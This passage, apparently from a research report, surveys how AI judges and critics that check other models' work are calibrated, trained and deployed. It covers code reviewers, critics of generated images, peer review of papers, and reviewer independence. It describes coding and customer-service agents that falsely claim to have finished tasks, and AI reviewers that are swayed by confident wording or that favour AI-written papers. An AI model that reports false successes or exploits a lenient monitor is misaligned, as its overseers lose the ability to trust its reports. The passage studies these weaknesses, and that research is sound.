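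They raised detection to 70% at the same limit by splitting the review into two steps. The model first searched the whole proof and its parts for possible errors. It then checked each suspected error separately, and the system rejected the proof only if this check confirmed that an error was real and serious enough to invalidate the result. On research-level problems, detection rose from 36% to 58%. The researchers chose the thresholds using the test proofs themselves, so a threshold fixed in advance might do less well. As with a veto, one confirmed error is still enough to reject a proof, but an unfounded complaint no longer causes a correct proof to be rejected unless it also passes the check.

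## Experiments that train or calibrate reviewers on failures

Besides combining reviewers in a panel, developers can change an individual reviewer by using work already known to be wrong. They can put examples of failures in its prompt, which takes a handful of examples. They can revise its instructions or its rejection threshold after comparing past verdicts with how the work turned out, which takes about a hundred. Or they can train the model's weights on labelled cases, which usually takes thousands.

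All three carry the same risk. A reviewer that sees mostly failures may learn only that failure is common, and then reject more good work as well as more bad work.

### Failure examples in the prompt

In the first method, a developer picks a few past works, labels each with the right verdict and the reason for it, and puts them in the prompt before the new work. The model's weights do not change, so the examples help only while they are in the prompt.

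Direct tests are scarce, and the closest ones come from medicine. *ROBoto2* (2025) had models assess clinical trials for risk of bias, and giving them one example of each possible answer made no substantial difference. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared AI judges with clinicians on whether a medical chatbot's answers were complete. When a judge passed an incomplete answer, the study classified the reason for the mistake. With one rating scale, adding examples reduced the share of these mistakes in which the judge had overlooked the omission from 77.0% to 49.9%, but the share in which it noticed the omission and dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27.3 percentage points. These figures cover only the incomplete answers that the judge passed, so they do not show that it passed fewer of them. Its unjustified complaints also changed, with more demands for detail that clinicians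 thought unnecessary.

### Instructions revised from past outcomes

At Meta, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, automated the second method:

1. The judge reviews about 125 code changes whose outcomes are known.
2. Wherever its verdict differs from the outcome, Claude Opus 4.7 reads the judge's reasoning and proposes a change to its instructions. Every new reason to reject must come with a new reason to approve.
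3. A second call to the model works the proposals into the prompt, within a length limit.
4. If the judge gives a score, the system also chooses the rejection threshold from the same code changes.
5. After at most five rounds, a separate set of changes decides which version to keep.

The researchers first tried this on patches Claude Opus 4.6 had written for tasks with known tests. Without seeing the tests, two Claude Opus 4.8 judges compared each patch with the one Meta had used. The rubric judge scored five weighted checks, and the pass/fail judge gave only a verdict. Of the 85 patches in the test set, 13 were wrong.

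The main measure was Scott's π, which corrects agreement for chance:

π = (A − E) / (1 − E), with E = q² + (1 − q)²

Here A is the share of verdicts that match the outcome, and q is the average of the share approved and the share correct. A judge that approved all 85 patches would agree with the tests 84.7% of the time, but its π would be −0.08.

In the table, precision is the share of rejected patches that were wrong. J and the false rejection rates are calculated from the paper's figures.

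| Judge | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches rejected | Precision | J | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric, original | 50% | 11% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Rubric, only the threshold refitted | 69% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Rubric, recalibrated | 64% | 5% | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Pass/fail, original | 38% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Pass/fail, recalibrated | 73% | 10% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

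The rubric judge gives a score, so the researchers could check whether changing the threshold alone would have worked as well. With the old instructions and a refitted threshold, the judge caught slightly more wrong patches than the recalibrated judge but rejected four times as many correct ones. Even the best threshold, chosen in hindsight on the test set, gave a π of only 0.42. The recalibrated judge's advantage over the refitted threshold was statistically significant in every run, so the new instructions improved its ability to tell correct patches from wrong ones.

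The pass/fail judge gives no score, so it can't be checked this way. After calibration it still caught every failure it had caught before, plus three or four more of the 13, but it also rejected six or seven more correct patches. Under the earlier bell-curve model, the implied scores of correct and wrong patches were 2.0 standard deviations apart before calibration and 1.9 after. This estimate is rough, because there were so few failures and, before calibration, less than one false rejection per run. A lower cutoff for rejection would explain the whole change, so the results don't show that calibration improved the judge's judgement.

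### A judge that got worse

Shahidi and colleagues also recalibrated a judge that Meta was using on an agent that makes code run faster. They labelled each change by whether the team merged or abandoned it. On 17 recent changes kept out of the calibration, π rose from 0.16 to 0.51. The judge approved all eight merged changes, up from six, and rejected five of the nine abandoned ones, up from four. Most of the improvement came from rejecting fewer good changes.

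On 16 older changes, π fell from 0.50 to −0.02. The judge rejected three of the eight abandoned changes, down from six, and approved five of the eight merged ones, also down from six. Twelve of the 16 changes came from three of the agent's earlier workflows, which produced only three of the 17 recent changes. The new instructions fitted the agent's current failures but made the judge worse at catching older ones. The researchers recommend recalibrating the judge whenever the agent changes.

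### When outcomes are poor labels

Teams sometimes abandon a sound change because another one has replaced it or a bot has closed it as stale, so abandonment is a noisy label for training a judge. To reduce this noise, *AutoRefine* has a "teacher" model read each change together with its outcome and drop the case if nothing visible explains the outcome. The teacher dropped 60% of the changes abandoned after review but only 5.5% of the merged ones.

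The teacher was itself over-agreeable. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, it dropped 13 of 24 merged changes mislabelled as abandoned but kept 19 of 22 abandoned changes mislabelled as merged. The researchers wrote its prompt to protect good changes, and say that other users could tune it differently. With this prompt, the teacher's filtering does little to stop a judge from learning that some bad work is good.

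Calibration also cannot supply missing evidence. Without Meta's own patch for comparison, the pass/fail judge initially approved everything, and after calibration it caught only five of the 13 failures in the validation set. Two teams of engineers did no better with the same material. Of 36 wrong patches, one team called only three incorrect and the other only four.

Where real failures are rare, reviewers may even need to be made more lenient. If one output in 1,000 is bad, a judge that always catches it but wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about ten false alarms for each real one. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which runs 21 AI judges on its educational software. The company softened the judges' instructions and kept a pool of severe failures to check that they still caught them. To save money, it stops each panel at the first approval. An output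 is therefore rejected only if every member rejects it, so a panel of lenient judges lets a great deal through.

### OpenAI's 2024 critic

The third method changes the model itself. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. OpenAI asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
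2. The contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what the bug was.
3. OpenAI used these rankings to train the critic with RLHF.
4. When the finished critic reviewed code, a search produced 28 candidate critiques and picked one by its score from the reward model plus an adjustable bonus for each problem raised.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors from the same pool, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each answer. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT invented problems and quibbled over trivial ones far more often than people did, but less often than ChatGPT. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false complaints than it did.

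A larger bonus for each problem led to critiques with more real bugs and more imaginary ones, so the search step only changed the threshold for reporting a problem. The training helped more, because even without the search, CriticGPT's critiques of natural errors were more complete and more precise than those from a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

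OpenAI's later code reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe, deliberately gives up some detection to avoid false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. Let P be the probability that a comment is right, S the cost that a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking it and F the damage from a false alarm. A comment is worth making when P·S − V − (1 − P)·F is positive, or

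P > (V + F) / (S + F)

If catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a report takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten, the reviewer should report any suspected bug that is more than 21% likely to be real. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could run code, and training for review improved the results further. OpenAI accepts more false alarms from the automatic checks that guide the training of its code-writing models than from the reviewer.

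### Training on test results

Training CriticGPT required people to write bugs and rank critiques. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, used test results instead. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to read the full record of a coding agent's work and decide whether it had solved the task. In the first stage, GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and explained why their outcomes differed. The Qwen model learned to imitate these explanations, which covered 10,390 attempts. In the second stage, it gave its own verdicts on many more attempts, with a reward of +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one. Half of those attempts had failed, so a model that always gave the same verdict would have averaged a reward of zero.

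The researchers tested each version on 43,445 attempts at tasks outside the training data. The last column applies the bell-curve model.

| Version | Failed attempts rejected | Successful attempts rejected | J | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| After imitation | 62% | 33% | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 64% | 15% | 0.49 | 1.4 |

Before training, the model rejected 51 of 14,704 failed attempts. It approved 85% of the failures and 85% of the successes, and gave no usable verdict on nearly all the rest. Imitation mainly made it stricter, and reinforcement learning then made it better at distinguishing failures from successes. The separation figure from before training is based on only 68 rejections, but the improvement from reinforcement learning is clear from the raw rates, because false rejections fell by more than half while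 detection of failures rose slightly.

The improvement was uneven across the three sources of tasks. On R2E-Gym, reinforcement learning lowered detection from 64% to 52%, and the final J was only 0.19. A single model produced every attempt in both training and testing, so the results do not show how well the reviewer would judge another author's work.

The reward can also discourage unfounded rejection. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model reads short programs, half of which contain one deliberate fault. It earns 0.3 for calling a program correct, whether or not it is. To claim a fault, it must supply an input meant to make the program fail, which earns a larger reward r if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Claiming a fault therefore has the higher expected reward only if the chance that the input works exceeds 0.3/r, so the model gains nothing by simply being stricter.

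In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small trained critics advised six coding agents as they worked and raised the share of tasks the agents solved by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. Untrained critics helped less, so most of the gain came from the training rather than from adding a second model.

### Two model families, one set of labels

*LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) compared training a critic with changing its model family. The critics check generated pictures. For example, if the request was for four handbags and the picture shows two, the critic should tell an image editor to add two more. An automatic object detector labeled the training images, 1,339 of them faulty and 191 correct, and the researchers showed the correct ones three times as often.

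After training, the Qwen critic listed exactly the right edits for 70.8% of faulty images, up from 33.3%. It called for edits to 6.5% of correct images, down from 22.0%, and to 89% of faulty ones, down from 91%. Some of the rise in exact diagnoses may come from learning which errors are common. Always choosing the most common error for each kind of request, without looking at the image, scored 49.1%, though it would also mean editing every correct image.

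The next table counts the results after editing, for 1,324 faulty images and 888 correct ones.

| Critic | Faulty images repaired | Correct images spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 226 | 23 |
| Molmo, untrained | 301 | 64 |
| Molmo, trained | 345 | 12 |
| Qwen, trained | 420 | 18 |

Switching from an untrained Qwen critic to an untrained Molmo critic, from another model family, increased both repairs and damage, with no significant net benefit. The two critics used different prompts and output formats, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of model family. Training on the same labels increased repairs and reduced damage in both families.

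The same detector supplied the labels and scored the results, so the critic may have learned some of the detector's mistakes. A person checked small samples and confirmed 60% of the trained Qwen critic's repairs and 80% of the untrained critic's. Adjusting for those rates shrinks the trained critic's advantage from 9.0 percentage points to about 3.4.

### Learning from human reviews

*ProReviewer*, the 8-billion-parameter model that found 27% of planted errors in scientific papers, was trained without planted errors. A larger model turned human reviews of 1,485 papers into step-by-step records of how a reviewer might have reached them, and *ProReviewer* learned to imitate these records. Reinforcement learning then rewarded complete, detailed reviews whose overall scores were close to human reviewers' scores.

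Another reviewer with the same base model, training stages and rewards found 17% of the errors. The difference is probably because *ProReviewer* reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims to verify and questions to resolve. When the researchers removed the log, AI judges' average score for its reviews fell from 0.57 to 0.35. Without any training the score was 0.13, and after imitation alone it was 0.19, largely because fewer than a third of those reviews followed the required format.

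These ablations measured review quality rather than error detection. The planted-error test included no unaltered papers, so the study cannot show whether *ProReviewer* also criticizes sound work more. Some of the errors missing from its final reviews had been recorded in its log. This was true of 44% of a sample of 50 missed errors in papers' conclusions.

### Errors unlike those in training

CriticGPT learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, but it was also useful outside code. When it reported a problem in a ChatGPT answer that one contractor had rated "flawless", a contractor who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. The 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so the comparison overstates its benefit.

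In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the trained Qwen critic closed 63% of the gap between the untrained critic and perfect instructions, both on the whole test and on objects absent from its training. On pictures from a stronger image generator, it closed only 27%. The kinds of error, such as a missing object or a wrong colour, were the same throughout, so the experiment does not test whether the training transfers to new kinds of error.

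In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) trained much simpler detectors, which score the words in an agent's messages without using a language model. The agents handled simulated customer requests, and a failure counted as a false success if the agent claimed to have finished, for example by announcing a refund that the database did not contain. On new tasks, a detector distinguished false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83. No prompted AI judge exceeded 0.65, even with a checklist or the full task specification. Because AUROC does not depend on the cutoff for flagging a failure, differences in strictness do not explain this gap.

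Advani also reports that, with 10% of cases flagged for human review, the detector found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge. The reported precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test cases but about 45% of the judge's, so flagging 10% of the judge's cases could have found at most about 22% of the false successes among them.

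The detectors worked almost as well on agents from model families they had not seen, with an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.94 on a random split of the data. Moving from airline to retail requests, or the reverse, lowered the AUROC to about 0.69 because the vocabulary differs. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised it to 0.79–0.83. A change in the agents' style is harder to prepare for. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure as confident reports of success, 20–25% of verdicts flipped for both the detectors and the AI judges.

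## AI reviews in real use

No one knows for certain which papers submitted to conferences and journals should be accepted, so studies of real peer review cannot count false approvals. They instead compare an AI reviewer's scores and comments with those of human reviewers, or with the final decision. Both standards are noisy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI score well above the human average is therefore evidence of leniency, but it does not prove that the paper was bad.

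### Reviews that people wrote with AI help

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from the conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. The researchers had no record of which reviewers had used AI, so they estimated AI use from word frequencies. They treated each text as a mixture of typical human wording and typical wording from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and calculated the AI share that made the text most probable. They counted a text as AI-assisted if that share was above 15%. By this measure, 27% of reviews and 3% of papers at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted. The method can't distinguish reviewers who asked a model to polish their opinion from those who asked it to supply one.

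The table shows mean ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Other reviews | AI-assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

The higher scores from AI-assisted reviews went mostly to weak papers. The researchers set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality, then compared the remaining reviews. When that review gave a score of 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones. The difference disappeared for good papers.

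AI-assisted reviews also matched the final decision slightly less often than human reviews did (73.8% against 77.7%). Among papers whose gauge review gave a 5, 91.6% of the mismatches were favourable reviews of papers that the conference later rejected.

Russo Latona and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The AI Review Lottery* that AI-assisted reviews raise both scores and acceptance rates. According to figures for ICLR cited by Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, at least 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted, and such reviews increased a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1%.

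Reviewers in these studies decided for themselves whether to use AI. Those who did may have been more generous to begin with, or in more of a hurry. Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers but not between reviewers. Randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without AI would rule out both. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS 2026 set up such an experiment, in which volunteer reviewers work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help.

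### Reviews that AI wrote alone

When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers without a person involved, it gave almost every ICLR paper a 6 or a 7. Its scores were hardly higher for better papers, so it would have recommended accepting many papers that people rejected. Human reviewers who used AI were much less generous. They may have lowered the model's score, asked it to be more critical, or used it only to write up their own criticisms.

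Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-5-mini, a newer model than GPT-4o, on 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The model's average score was 6.86, compared with 5.70 for human reviewers. It scored papers about 2.5 points higher than people did when the human average was 3.5, but about 0.3 points lower when the human average was 7.5.

They then asked what would happen if a conference accepted every paper that the model scored at 5 or above. At least 95% of accepted papers had human scores that met this cutoff. The model would have accepted 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected, and 294 of 300 that it had accepted in the ordinary category. If the conference's decisions were correct, the false approval rate would be 96%, the false rejection rate 2% and J 0.02. Much of this failure is due to the model scoring more leniently than the human reviewers whose scores set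 the cutoff. The model gave half of the ICLR papers an 8, so a cutoff fitted to its own scale would have rejected many more.

A stricter prompt did not fix the problem. When told to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee, the model gave an 8 to only 7% of papers, down from 50%. But the share that scored 5 or less rose only from 18% to 20%, because most of the affected papers received a 6 instead.

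### Severity varies between models

Not all newer models are generous reviewers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) had three models review 300 ICLR 2026 papers on matched topics: 100 rejected papers, 100 posters (the ordinary form of acceptance) and 100 talks (reserved for a small group of accepted papers).

| Reviewer | Median score, rejected | Median score, posters | Median score, talks |
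|---|---|---|---|
| People (average per paper) | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were about as strict as people on rejected papers and posters, and stricter on talks. Gemini was more generous in every group and gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but unlike the human reviewers, none distinguished talks from posters.

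The range is even wider among other models. In *Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), six models scored versions of the same 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of which had been accepted. Average scores ran from 3.6 for GPT-5.5 to 8.0 for Qwen3 VL, an open model. With the study's acceptance cutoff of 4.5, GPT-5.5 would be a harsh reviewer and Qwen3 VL would accept nearly everything.

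The set-up also affects scores. In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5.5 played the reviewers, the authors who answered them and the chair, and its scores averaged 5.4 on another sample of ICLR papers. That sample contained a smaller share of accepted papers, so better papers cannot explain the higher average. A conference that sets a cutoff for one model and prompt cannot assume that it will suit another.

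### Harsher final decisions

After the reviews come in, an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees several papers) writes a metareview, which weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. By the word-frequency measure, 49% of metareviews at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted. Sharma and colleagues compared papers with similar review scores and found that the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher if the metareview was AI-assisted.

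The result reversed when GPT-4o wrote the metareview alone. Given the human reviews of 230 papers, it recommended accepting 44, all of which were among the 107 the conference had accepted. If we again treat the conference's decisions as correct, the model made no false approvals and rejected 59% of the good papers, which gives a J of 0.41.

The same model scored papers leniently but was strict when deciding whether to accept them. Its J was also far from zero, probably because it had the human reviews to work from. The researchers suggest that it interpreted the scale too literally. An 8 at ICLR officially means only "accept", though people treat it as the mark of a very good paper. A model that follows the labels would give high scores to papers it judges acceptable, and would count the lower scores that people give against them.

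Chairs who used AI evidently did not just copy its decisions, or they would have accepted fewer papers. They may have used it mainly for acceptances, which are easier to summarise, and written the rejections themselves.

### The dispute over favouritism

Sharma and colleagues argue that AI-assisted reviews are lenient in general, rather than biased towards AI-assisted papers. In the first table, AI-assisted papers gained 0.63 points from these reviews and other papers only 0.25. But AI-assisted papers were more common among weak submissions, and weak papers gain the most from a lenient reviewer, whoever wrote them.

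A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 without reading it couldn't favour either ordinary or AI-assisted papers, but its scores would exceed the human averages in the table by 1.38 points for ordinary papers and 2.35 for AI-assisted ones. GPT-4o's reviews of ICLR 2025 papers showed a similar pattern, scoring ordinary papers 1.62 points above human reviewers and AI-assisted ones 2.25 points above. Among accepted papers, where AI-assisted work was no weaker, this difference between the two groups disappeared.

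To hold quality constant in the real reviews, the researchers compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper, for 10,945 papers that had both. The extra gain for AI-assisted papers shrank from 0.38 points to 0.10, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). They also found no significant extra gain at any of four quality levels, but these tests were weak because each level contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers. A regression comparing different papers of similar quality still showed an extra gain of about 0.5 points in the middle of the range. General leniency explains most of the apparent favouritism, but a modest preference remains possible.

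*LLM-REVal* reports such a preference in a simulation. Li and colleagues took 100 ICLR papers by human authors and had DeepSeek models write a matching paper from each one's keywords. Running the experiments would have cost too much, so the models predicted the results. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers capped the predicted improvement over earlier methods at the improvement in the matched human paper. Reviewers then scored both sets, and papers with an average score of at least 6 counted as accepted.

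| Reviewer | Mean score, human papers | Mean score, AI papers | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

Leniency alone would not produce this result if the AI-written papers were worse, because it narrows the gap between weak and strong papers without putting the weak ones ahead. In the conference data, AI-assisted papers received lower scores than other papers even from AI-assisted reviewers. The simulation therefore suggests either that the reviewers preferred AI-written papers or that those papers were at least as good as the human ones, judged on the text alone.

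There is little evidence on their quality. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science compared 15 of the 100 pairs without knowing who wrote each paper. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the AI paper in 10, with three ties. If they had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The researchers had also picked the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers favoured the AI paper most strongly, where those reviewers were most likely to have been wrong.

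"AI paper" also means different things in the two studies. In the conference data, it is usually a person's research with some AI wording. In the simulation, a model wrote everything, including results of experiments that nobody had run. The reviewers accepted more than half of these papers, a clear case of missing evidence, since nothing in the text could show whether the experiments had taken place.

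Style may account for much of the preference for AI-written papers in simulation. When a model reworded 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing their results, average scores rose from 5.69 to 5.94, a gain about as large as the AI-written papers' advantage.

Li and colleagues also found that, among papers with the same human score, all three AI reviewers scored papers exposing the failures or risks of AI models 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers proposing new methods. The researchers suspect that training towards positive responses is responsible. If so, the training that makes a reviewer generous to most papers can also make it harsh on critical ones.

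### Similar reviews and the effect of wording

If AI reviewers repeat one another, adding more of them gives an editor little new information. Baumann and colleagues measured this repetition by converting each review into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Reviews with similar content and wording score close to 1. Reviews of the same paper had an average score of 0.81 when written by humans and 0.88 when written by AI. AI reviewers also reused questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in real ICLR reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

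The difference was smaller in real conference reviews. Detection software labelled 21% of 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Among these, reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 among the other reviews, some of which people wrote with AI help.

Reviews with similar text can still have different scores. Baumann and colleagues report that reviewers' scores had an average correlation of 0.48 at Agents4Science, a conference with AI authors and AI reviewers. This means one reviewer's scores account for only about 23% of the variation in another's. Correlation also doesn't measure constant differences in strictness, so two reviewers' scores could be perfectly correlated even if one scored every paper three points higher.

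Baumann and colleagues also tested how well review scores predicted the final decisions on 8,015 papers from ICLR 2026. Average human scores had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for average scores from AI-generated reviews. Part of this gap is probably because only about one review in five was AI-generated, so the human average was usually based on more reviews and was less noisy. The decisions also depended on these same reviews, and chairs may have given less weight to those that looked automated.

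Rewording a paper can raise its score without improving the research. After a model rewrote 60 papers without adding experiments, AI reviewers scored them 0.45 points higher on average. Clearer prose may explain some of that gain, but where the rewriting changed the substance, it mostly added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues isolated one aspect of style by producing a confident and a cautious version of each of their 504 papers, keeping the scientific content the same. The last two columns show the share of papers for which the reviewer accepted only one version.

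| Reviewer | Mean, confident | Mean, cautious | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GLM4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma3 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every reviewer gave the confident versions higher scores on average. Many of Gemini's changed decisions are noise, because its scores for the same paper typically varied by more than a point between runs. Gemma3 and Qwen3 VL changed few decisions only because they accepted almost every version.

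The effect comes mainly from lower scores for the cautious versions. These contained about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, and all six models scored them below the originals. Only two models scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. A reviewer that marks careful authors down for hedging rewards overstatement, although some readers might reasonably take hedging this heavy as a sign of weaker evidence.

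### Experts' ratings of AI criticisms

The studies so far judge AI reviews mainly by their scores, but ratings of the comments themselves are much more favourable. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers could search the web and open each paper's supplementary files and code, but they could not open the publisher's pages. For each criticism, a scientist in the field decided whether it was correct, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

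| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of its criticisms met all three standards. That comparison favours short lists, which can be limited to the strongest points. The AI reviewers could raise at most five points, while people could raise as many as they liked, including typos. The scientists gave the highest combined rating to 544 criticisms from the top-rated human reviewers and 259 from GPT-5.2. They could probably tell which reviews were by AI, because those had a distinctive format.

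About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of those were correct. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a physics paper's equations with its code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had used. The scientist who rated this comment said that checking code takes too long to do regularly.

The three AI reviewers repeated one another far more than people did. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from people. Together, the three AI reviewers raised only 46% of the points that people raised. One AI reviewer would therefore add something to a human panel, but three would add much less than three times as much.

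The largest deployment so far, at the AAAI-26 conference, had similar results. The conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. According to Baumann and colleagues' summary of a follow-up survey, respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising new points. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors.

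*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the stronger claim that AI reviews did better than expert human reviews on every criterion. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays experts well to help authors improve drafts, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated them high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 papers, in one condition with the same instructions as the experts and no other tools. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. This reverses the finding on correctness from the *Nature* papers, perhaps because the model is newer or because the two studies checked claims differently.

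GPT-5.5 did most of the judging, and it may have favoured the AI reviews even though it comes from a different developer than Claude. Models can prefer text by other models, and Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, even across families. To address this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style had decided the result, checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, and had former journal editors judge a sample of the pairs. The editors also preferred the AI reviews, so the result does not depend on the AI judge alone.

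The paper cites earlier comparisons with mixed results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles at the journal *BMJ Open*. Two editors at a cardiology journal rated human and AI reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were which, and they scored the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

The Harvard service tells its reviewers not to consider whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal. The experiment therefore measures how helpful the reviews are to authors and offers no evidence on whether Claude would approve a paper it should reject. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

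### Useful comments with generous scores

A review can help an author even if its score is far too high, because writing criticisms and scoring a paper are different tasks. An author can act on any correct criticism, however good the rest of the paper is, but an editor also has to know how serious the problems are and how the paper compares with others.

The scientists found AI reviewers weakest at judging severity. In 54 comments, they complained that a reviewer lacked knowledge of the field's norms, and in 46 that its demands were too harsh or out of scope. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The paper did omit that detail, but CERN keeps such material internally and particle physicists do not expect authors to publish it. In another 37 comments, the scientists noted that something a reviewer had called missing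 was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a study of air pollution for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the authors had described a correction for it.

These complaints are about harshness, but the same weakness can also make scores too generous. The AI reviewers wrote between two and five criticisms of every paper, good or bad. A reviewer that always finds a few problems and can't tell a fatal one from a routine one has little basis for separating good papers from bad ones, so its scores will bunch together. Whether they bunch around 4 or 7 depends on the model and the prompt. Similarly, most of the reviews in Nguyen and Bagci's experiment quoted a wrong number but hardly lowered the score.

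If an AI reviewer's scores are uniformly too high, an editor can correct for this by comparing papers with one another instead of with a fixed cutoff. That works only if the scores carry some information about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores distinguished accepted ICLR papers from rejected ones with an AUROC of 0.71. GPT-4o's scores of 6 and 7 carried very little information about quality.

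## Reviewers from a separate institution

A company that reviews its own agents' code can choose the AI model that does the review, rewrite the model's prompt and discard its score. Moving the review to a separate institution takes some or all of these decisions away from the party under review. Researchers who submit a paper to a conference, for example, cannot make any of these decisions about the AI model that the conference uses to review it.

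### Three kinds of independence

Software engineers dealt with this problem long before language models. The engineering association IEEE (2025) publishes a standard, IEEE 1012, for checking that a system meets its requirements and suits its intended use. It distinguishes three kinds of independence:

- Technical: the reviewers did not help to build the system, and they form their own understanding of the problem.
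- Managerial: the reviewers decide what to examine and how, and they report their findings without needing the developer's permission.
- Financial: someone outside the development team controls the budget, so the developer can't end the review by withholding money.

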